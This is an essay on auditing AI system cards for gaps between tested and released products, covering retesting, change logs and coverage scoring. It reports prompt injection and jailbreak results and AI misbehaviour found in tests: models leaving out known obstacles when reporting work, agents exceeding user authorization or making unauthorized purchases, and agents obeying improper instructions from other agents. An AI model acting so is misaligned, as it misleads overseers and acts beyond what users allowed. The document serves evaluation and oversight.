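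Image output had the longest gap between testing and release. Red teamers used a version that could generate images by late June 2024, but customers didn't get the feature until 2025. Their findings would have been weak evidence about the version customers received, so OpenAI was right to publish an addendum.

OpenAI also later offered fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues had published their findings on GPT-3.5 Turbo the year before, so OpenAI could have foreseen that fine-tuning might make the model less safe. It could have warned customers with one sentence in the card on whether it planned to offer fine-tuning and whether it had tested any fine-tuned copies.

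### Products released before their cards

In early 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports, before publishing the agent's system card. Google did the same with its model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The order of publication doesn't mean that either company skipped testing, but the first users had to decide whether to trust these products without any published results. A date beside each test, such as "We finished these tests on January 28", would show which results a company had at release and give outsiders a specific claim to check.

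OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and planned no separate system card for it. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This reason is somewhat persuasive for risks that depend on a model being more capable than anything already available. But it barely applies to prompt injection or fine-tuning, where a less capable model can easily be less safe, and customers did later fine-tune GPT-4.1.

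### Testing the August version of GPT-5 in October

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 27, 2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from August 15 and the other deployed on October 3. The company had created new tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and it ran them retrospectively on the August version.

| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version |
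| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The August version gave disallowed responses to nearly three-quarters of the mental health prompts. OpenAI had again deliberately chosen difficult prompts, so this doesn't mean the model failed most users in distress. The result is still troubling because ChatGPT's users had that version for seven weeks, and its scores on the existing self-harm tests barely suggested a problem this large.

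OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the August scores as well as the October ones, and for noting that the tests were not available when the August version launched. The October scores alone would have looked like routine good results. Without the note, a reader might think the company had released the August version despite knowing it had scored 0.273.

The addendum doesn't include the dates of OpenAI's new tests. The results could have influenced the decision to deploy the October version only if OpenAI tested it before October 3, the day it was deployed. Later tests could only confirm or call into question a decision OpenAI had already made. The publication date, 24 days after deployment, is consistent with either timing.

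In its addendum for GPT-5.1, dated November 12, OpenAI said that its safety review before deployment now included the new tests. This is probably the best outcome for a test that comes too late for one version, since the next version's users benefit from having it run before release.

### The bug bounty for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on July 24, 2026, without one prompt injection test. For earlier models, the company had reported results from a live bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 wasn't ready, so Anthropic promised to add the results later.

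A live bounty can find problems that the other tests miss. The outside benchmark in the card used 1,130 attacks that people had already developed against other models. Opus 5 resisted nearly all of them, but bounty participants who can see how Opus 5 responds may develop attacks that work better against it.

A copy of the card saved in July can't contain the bounty results, so anyone who cites the section should check the current version. The Anthropic card's table of contents lists no change log, so a reader may have to compare two copies to see what changed. The results could become much less useful if they take too long, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and customers who switched to it need to know how well that model resists attack.

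### What should trigger a new test

Developers can't repeat every test after every change, but some changes are much more likely than others to make an old result misleading. These six should each lead to at least some new testing:

| Change | Example | What to test first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New modality | A chat app starts generating images | Harmful images, including ones made from harmless-looking requests |
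| New tool | A voice assistant gets a browser | Prompt injection and harmful tasks |
| New permission | An agent that drafted emails can now send them | The same attacks and ordinary tasks, with sending allowed |
| New user group | A product for adults opens to teenagers | Risks that are greater at that age, such as advice on dieting |
| Changed safeguard | A developer replaces a classifier | Attacks it should stop and harmless requests it might block |
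| New default model | An app switches to another version | All the automated tests for that surface |

Readers can easily miss a new default model because its name may stay the same. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the one from July. OpenAI sensibly called the two the July and August versions in its update card.

GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT, had changed at least twice under the same name. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 83.9% of the original version's replies were safe, compared with 85.2% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. Someone who relied on the original score in July would have thought unsafe replies were about five times as common as they were. The next version did worse (see the earlier section on long conversations), so an outdated score can also make a model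 look safer than it is.

An update can also make a model worse in areas its developer wasn't trying to change. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 was much better on mental health, but OpenAI reported in the addendum that its hallucination rate on about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. This is a good reason to rerun all the easy-to-run automated tests after a model change and reserve experts for the risks most likely to have changed.

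New user groups are easy to overlook when they are already using the product. Teenagers had been using ChatGPT for years before OpenAI first included dedicated tests for users under 18 in a system card, in August 2026. OpenAI may have run such tests privately before then, but parents couldn't see the results. They would have had reason to want them, because the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored only 0.635 on difficult prompts about eating disorders, compared with 0.808 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol.

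When OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, 2026, it did much of the retesting that new tools and permissions call for. Dots are agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and contact users through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack. They use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already tested extensively. On launch day, the company published an appendix with tests of what was different about dots, rather than simply carrying over the earlier results.

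One difference is that dots may read incoming email while the user is doing something else. OpenAI tested them in 100 simulations with 500 emails each. A third of the emails were attacks, and none of these 16,600 succeeded. This is a strong result, but with a sample of 100, the true share of such simulations containing a successful attack could still be up to about 3%.

Another test measured whether dots kept to the limits of each task when they did several in a row. They went moderately beyond what the user had authorized in 8.6% of cases when there were five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. None of these violations was severe, but testing one task at a time would not have shown the increase.

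OpenAI used smaller checks where it had less reason to expect a difference. In one such check, its safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots, compared with 85% in the Codex harness. The similar rates support applying more detailed results about the same safeguards to dots. But the appendix has no separate results for text messages or Slack, so readers don't know whether dots handle malicious messages there as well as they do in email.

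Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots shared sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies and retested selected scenarios. It then released dots with some known vulnerabilities, which it judged difficult to exploit. A customer connecting a dot to a company's files would reasonably want to know when OpenAI fixes these vulnerabilities, so the card should include a dated entry for each fix.

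After changing a safeguard, a developer should test it against new attacks as well as the one that prompted the change. While preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found a jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak succeeded on none of the tasks. That result shows that OpenAI dealt with one attack, but it gives little evidence about others. The UK AI Security Institute found other jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected to find more.

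A better attack can make a result outdated even if the product stays the same. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on OpenAI's test of injection attacks through connected apps. OpenAI then added results from GPT-Red, an AI model trained to invent attacks. In the Astra card two months later, OpenAI retired the test as too easy. It also reported that robustness to GPT-Red's indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure is presumably Sol's. If so, nearly 4% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks worked on a model that had resisted every attack in the connected-apps test.

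Developers can commit to some of these triggers in advance, as OpenAI did when it promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools. They can also retest on a fixed schedule. For an agent that handles money or private files, repeating the injection tests every three months would be reasonable even if the product hadn't changed.

### Revised cards, addenda and separate cards

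Revising the original card keeps everything in one place, which works well for corrections and for adding missing results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI put the label "Added August 3, 2026" right beside the new GPT-Red passage. The label helps because the card is still dated July 9 at the top, and many readers will go straight to the section they need without checking the change log.

The main risk of revising a card is that readers lose track of what it used to contain. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. The log entry identifies the test and the reason, but not the old or new scores, so someone who had quoted the old score can't tell from the entry whether the error was trivial. OpenAI also disclosed that it had removed a chart from another section "to reduce confusion". Readers need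 access to the earlier version to judge whether removing it was a good decision.

OpenAI handled another change on September 22 better. After updating some of its alignment tests, it added a note to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers can see that the tests changed, so they don't have to guess whether a different score means the model changed.

An addendum leaves the original card unchanged, so readers can still see what the developer reported at launch. It works well for a new version of the same product, such as the October update to GPT-5. But several addenda can be hard to follow. OpenAI first described GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card, and its safety page also lists an October 2026 update for Sol and Luna and a separate Luna addendum dated October 29. Someone who found only the appendix could easily rely on results for an outdated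 version.

A separate card makes sense for a product with its own risks, such as a voice model or image generator, or when old and new versions remain in use together, as they did with GPT-5.6 in August. But it may depend on another card that keeps changing. For example, the August card refers readers to the July one for details of the safeguards. Such a link should include the date of the version cited.

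Newer cards are also a poor source for an older model's original scores. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. Someone investigating what a company knew when it released a model should use the card from that time.

Whichever format it chooses, a developer should keep one page that lists each surface, the version it currently runs and the documents that apply to it. OpenAI's safety page is a useful start, but it lists documents by title, so a person who uses ChatGPT Voice would first have to find out which GPT-Live model they are talking to.

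### Writing a change-log entry

An entry such as "Updated the safety section" is nearly useless, because a reader can't tell whether the product changed, the developer ran a new test or someone corrected a typing error. For an imaginary shopping agent, a good entry might read:

> October 14, 2026: On October 12 we allowed the browser agent to pay with a saved card. On October 5–7, we repeated our 200 prompt injection scenarios from May with payments enabled. Attacks succeeded in 9 scenarios, up from 4 in May. We then required the agent to ask before every payment and ran the scenarios again on October 9, when attacks succeeded in 3. All three tests used the app's normal safeguards. We have not retested requests made by voice. The May results remain in the card, labeled "payments disabled".

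An entry for a correction should give the old figure, the new figure and the cause of the error. If the developer has only reworded something, one sentence is enough: "We clarified how we ran the May test and did no new testing."

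## Checking whether a published report covers what was released

An outsider can check a system card without access to the model by listing what the developer released and looking up what the card reports about each item. A school or hospital can do this before signing a contract. The check shows which surfaces have published evidence behind them, but not whether the tests were good or the product is safe.

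### How to audit a card

1. List the surfaces before opening the card. Someone who reads the card first will tend to list the surfaces it covers.
2. Save a dated copy of the card, its change log and any addenda, because the developer may revise them.
3. Search for each surface under several names. Tests of a browser agent might appear under "computer use", "agentic" or a product name.
4. Read the passage and give the surface one of four codes: direct test, carried-over result, reasoned exemption, or nothing on the matter. Copy the sentence that supports the code, with its section number.
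5. Record the date of the test and the settings, writing "not stated" where necessary.
6. Give a second person the card and the list of surfaces, but not the codes, and ask them to repeat the work.

A sentence such as "We have not tested this" gives no more evidence of safety than saying nothing, so the auditor should put it under the fourth code. They should also add the note "gap admitted", because the developer has at least warned its readers. The auditor should mark a section "unread" until they have read all of it, since a heading only shows that the section exists.

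Coders will probably disagree most often in step 4. For example, OpenAI ran its main safety test of GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations drawn from real use, but without system-level safeguards. One coder might call this a direct test of ChatGPT, and another might call it a result carried over from the bare model. Both readings are defensible, so coders need to agree on a rule in advance. The audit below counts a test as direct if it used the same kind of input and tools as the surface, and records missing safeguards as a setting.

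High agreement between coders can be partly due to chance. If two coders each marked seven of ten surfaces as directly tested, choosing at random, they would agree on 5.8 surfaces on average, so agreement on eight is less impressive than it sounds. With so few surfaces, the two disagreements are more useful than any statistic, because each probably points to a sentence that readers can interpret in two ways.

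### OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users get both models in ChatGPT Work and Codex, and developers can pay for either through the API, with an "Ultrafast" option. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also promotes the models' computer use. Rojas doesn't mention free users or ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so an auditor would have to check those separately.

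The list should also provisionally include ChatGPT Voice, which may delegate to the new models, and dots, which may move to them from GPT-6 Astra.

The last column of the table is a first pass at coding the GPT-6.2 card, and none of its entries is final. It relies on section headings and on the main findings reproduced by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and it uses that piece's section numbers. The middle column covers the September card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.2 Astra replaced. It codes that card up to section 8.6, plus the appendix on dots.

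| Surface | GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-6.2 card, first pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text chat | Direct test, safeguards off (4.1.1) | Unread; start with section 3 |
| Image input | Direct test (4.2) | Unread; start with section 3 |
| Chat with plugins | Direct test (4.1.3) | Unread; start with section 3 |
| Codex | Direct test (8.2.1, 8.6) | "Agentic workloads" in the overview, no product named; section 4 unread |
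| Computer and browser use | Direct test (8.4) | As for Codex |
| Several agents together | Gap admitted (8.5) | Heading only: "Don't Help Peer" (4.1.5) |
| Dots | Direct test (appendix) | Unread; first check whether dots use GPT-6.2 |
| API | Unclear (8.3) | Unread |
| Ultrafast option | Unread | Unread |
| Voice | Unread; GPT-Live has its own card | Unread; "Realtime Model Safeguards" (2.2.4) is probably about something else |

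The voice row shows why a keyword search isn't enough. The GPT-6.2 section "Realtime Model Safeguards" is more likely to be about live checks on the model's output than about speech, but someone looking for voice tests could easily stop there because OpenAI sells realtime voice products. OpenAI used the same heading in the safeguards chapter of its July card for GPT-5.6, and that card's introduction describes scanning some conversations so that unsafe replies can be blocked in real time.

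None of the seven main findings in Mowshowitz's account names a product. One is that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A company that uses Codex would want to know whether OpenAI saw this in Codex, in ChatGPT Work or only in a test harness. The full sections, one of which is headed "Blocker Deception", may answer that, but even a short overview has room to name the product.

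The card also covers two models, so a complete audit needs 20 codes instead of 10. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol doesn't, so a result for one model may not apply to the other.

An auditor needs to check the test settings in the September card as carefully as the codes. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorized purchases. Without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user first, the rate was 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. An auditor who copied the first pair would report that Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's, but with the default policy it was less than three times Astra's.

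Coverage of the API is hard to code because no heading in those sections mentions the API. However, OpenAI says in section 8.3 that it tested for deceptive behavior without the standard developer prompt that all its own products include. Those results may therefore describe a customer's API product better than they describe ChatGPT, but a reader would have to notice that one sentence to realize this.

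OpenAI also discloses the gap in its multi-agent testing in a single sentence. It had noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user in Codex communicate with each other, and it states that none of its measurements capture this. It did test how Astra responds to messages from unrelated agents. Astra followed none of the improper instructions on a simulated message board, while GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time. An auditor who coded all interaction between agents as tested because of that result would miss the gap.

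An auditor has to check the last column of the table separately from the middle one. OpenAI probably reused many of its tests, but the contents of its cards can change within weeks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, the table of contents goes straight from tests for users under 18 to vision. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section called "Agentic Safe Completions" between those two. The October 7 update may cover agents under another heading, so an auditor has to read past the table of contents to find out.

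### Outside tests of GPT-6.2

Reports by outside testers can supply dates and settings that a card lacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, includes a timeline of the testing. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

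SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra on, among other things, requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers off, an early configuration refused only 2.1% of these requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated configuration that refused all of them with the classifiers still off. All three configurations with production safeguards also refused every request. A reported refusal rate of 100% would therefore be correct for four configurations but far too high for the early one, so an auditor needs to record the configuration tested as well as the model's name and score.

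The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem by stating in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the team switched off the cyber safeguards, so "these results do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The test measures the models' ability to break into a simulated company network, so an auditor shouldn't count it as a test of Codex or the API as customers get them.

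### Google's Gemini 4 Argon report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its table of contents is organized by risk, with chapters on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. From the introduction to the start of the alignment assessment, no heading names an app, an API, a voice mode or a browser agent.

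A first pass would therefore leave every surface unread, which says nothing about how many Google tested. The table of contents does suggest where to look:

- "Trusted Access" (2.5), for groups of users who may get different safeguards
- "Elicitation" (3.1.2), for how testers got the most out of the model, and probably for tools and settings
- "Adversarial Robustness" (3.3.2), for whether the safeguards were on
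- "Assessment scope" (3.4.3.2), for what Google included when it judged the risk of losing control of the model

The "coverage" in Google's "Coverage Evaluations" (3.3.1) probably refers to the range of harmful requests that the safeguards catch, since the two subsections are on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reader checking which surfaces Google covered could easily misread the heading, as with "Realtime" in the OpenAI card.

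Organizing a report by risk makes sense for questions such as whether a model can supply enough information to help build a weapon, because the answer depends mostly on the model. It works less well for prompt injection, because a model's vulnerability can be very different in a browser and a chat window. Someone deciding whether to connect Gemini to their email would have to search several chapters for the relevant test, then check any separate model card and product pages before concluding that there wasn't one. Google could make this easier with a one-page table listing the section numbers for each surface.

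An auditor also shouldn't rank OpenAI above Google just because "Vision" and "Agentic Safe Completions" are easy to find in OpenAI's September table of contents. Clear headings make a report easier to audit, but Google may have run equally good tests and described them in the middle of a chapter.

### Turning the codes into a score

The codes for ten surfaces can be turned into a percentage. Suppose a full reading of the GPT-6.2 card finds the same six direct tests as in the September card, an admitted gap on several agents, and nothing on the API, Ultrafast or voice. Six of the ten surfaces would count as directly tested, for a score of 60%.

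That treats a conversation about recipes the same as an agent with access to a company's files. The auditor could instead weight each surface by how much people use it or how much harm a failure could do. The weights below are invented.

| Surface | Direct test? | Share of use | Share of potential harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text chat | Yes | 50% | 5% |
| Image input | Yes | 10% | 5% |
| Chat with plugins | Yes | 5% | 10% |
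| Codex | Yes | 12% | 12% |
| Computer and browser use | Yes | 3% | 12% |
| Dots | Yes | 2% | 6% |
| Several agents together | No | 1% | 15% |
| API | No | 10% | 25% |
| Ultrafast option | No | 2% | 5% |
| Voice | No | 5% | 5% |
| **Score** | **60%** | **82%** | **50%** |

The same ten codes now give 60%, 82% or 50%. Text chat accounts for much of the 82% score, which is weighted by use. The API lowers the score weighted by harm, where it gets a weight of 25% because developers can connect it to almost anything and write their own instructions. That weight is only a judgment, and giving the API 10% and the other 15 points to Codex would raise the score from 50% to 65%.

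The score also depends on how the auditor divides the surfaces. If the auditor split text chat into the website, iPhone app and Android app, and counted all three as tested, the unweighted score would rise from 60% to 67% without any new evidence.

A bigger problem is that one test of one risk is enough to count a surface as covered. Suppose the auditor looks for six risks on each of the ten surfaces, and finds results for only two of them on each of the six tested surfaces. The card then covers 12 of 60 combinations of surface and risk, or 20%. A developer could accurately say that the card covers 60% of surfaces, and a critic that it covers 20% of combinations.

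The auditor should therefore publish the table and name the most dangerous gaps. A score can still be useful for comparing two versions of the same card if the list and the weights stay the same.

### How common gaps are

The best survey of this kind is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 AI agents, including its tools, when it needed a person's approval and who had tested it. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The Index lists 25 agents with no published internal safety results and 23 with no published third-party testing.

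The researchers chose the 30 agents from 95 candidates, keeping those that could act with little supervision, were open to the public, worked without programming skills, and were popular or came from a large or prominent developer. The sample includes 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. It excludes limited previews and agents that do only one kind of work, such as GitHub Copilot. The figures therefore apply to prominent general-purpose agents, and small developers may well publish less.

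The Index is also nearly a year old. Its cut-off date was December 31, 2025, so it can't include anything developers published in 2026, such as OpenAI's appendix on dots.

Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent, not about the model inside it. This is the right rule for an audit of surfaces, because a test of the model is at best a carried-over result for the agent. But the Index does not show that 26 of 30 agents run on untested models. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many of the agents without safety results of their own probably use a model that its developer has tested and reported on.

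The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and only 4 of the 30 entries drew substantive comments (a separate count from the four agents with their own safety evaluations). With so few replies, the researchers may have missed documents that a developer could have pointed out. They sensibly wrote "None found" when they had found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist.

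A second annotator checked every entry, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (under 3%) by discussion. Reviewers may be inclined to accept an existing answer, so two people who code a report independently should expect to disagree more often.

Sources differ on how many of the 1,350 fields have missing information, giving either 227 (17%) or 198 (15%). The choice makes little difference, but the paper gives 227, so that is the number to cite for it. The 198 may come from a different version, since the Index accepts corrections after publication, but this is a guess.

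Either total overstates how much developers disclosed about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. If those 135 are among the 227 empty fields, only 92 of the other 1,110 were empty, or about 8%. Developers were much more likely to publish a price or a release date than a safety result.

### Missing results and missing tests

An auditor who finds no result for a surface can't conclude that nobody tested it. AISI published its cyber results on December 1, and SecureBio published its account of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2. Someone who searched the day after the release would have found neither report, though SecureBio had already finished its tests.

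Developers also add results late. OpenAI added prompt injection tests to the GPT-5.6 card in August. An auditor working on July 20 couldn't have known whether OpenAI had already run those tests, was still running them or hadn't thought of them.

A missing result is more worrying when the developer usually publishes its results, because the surface is more likely to be untested. Suppose a company tests half of its 100 deployment surfaces. If it publishes 80% of its results, 60 surfaces will have no published result, and 50 of those (83%) will be untested. If it publishes only 20%, 90 surfaces will have no published result, and the same 50 untested surfaces will make up 56% of them.

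Outsiders rarely know either rate, so the auditor should write "no published result found as of December 5, 2026" instead of "not tested", and ask the developer. The auditor can record the reply, or the lack of one, in the table with the date. A customer still can't rely on an unpublished test.

### Signs of a weak report

The clearest warning sign is a sentence such as "The model was tested extensively for safety" that doesn't name the surface tested. It could describe a week of attacks on the finished app or 500 written prompts sent to an early version through an internal tool. If most results in a card omit the surface, the auditor will have little to put in the table.

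An average that pools several surfaces can also hide a weakness in one of them. On a set of 1,810 prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan, OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If coding, tool use and computer use counted equally, 8.5% could mean 8.5% on each, or 2% in coding, 3.5% in tool use and 20% in computer use. The 20% would matter a lot to someone about to let the agent operate their laptop. The improvement over Sol is still good news, but the auditor can't enter 8.5% for any one surface.

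In tests of GPT-5.6, prompt injection worked more often through tools and outside content than directly through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A single average would also have hidden this difference.

A report is also weak if readers can't tell whether the test settings match what people use. OpenAI handled this well by explaining its settings in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6. It measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because these account for the vast majority of use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find their upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but an auditor should note that the safety scores may not hold for someone who turns the reasoning setting up. Without OpenAI's explanation, that person would have no reason to suspect a difference.

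Finally, a weak report doesn't state the limits of its broadest claims. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 does state them. OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often the new model would break its content rules, and estimated, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy. The card states that OpenAI tested only Sol, used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models, and left out conversations that weren't purely text. Without these limits, readers could assume the estimate covered all of ChatGPT and the whole GPT-5.6 family. From this forecast, an auditor can record a direct test only for Sol in text chat, not for Terra, Luna or image input.
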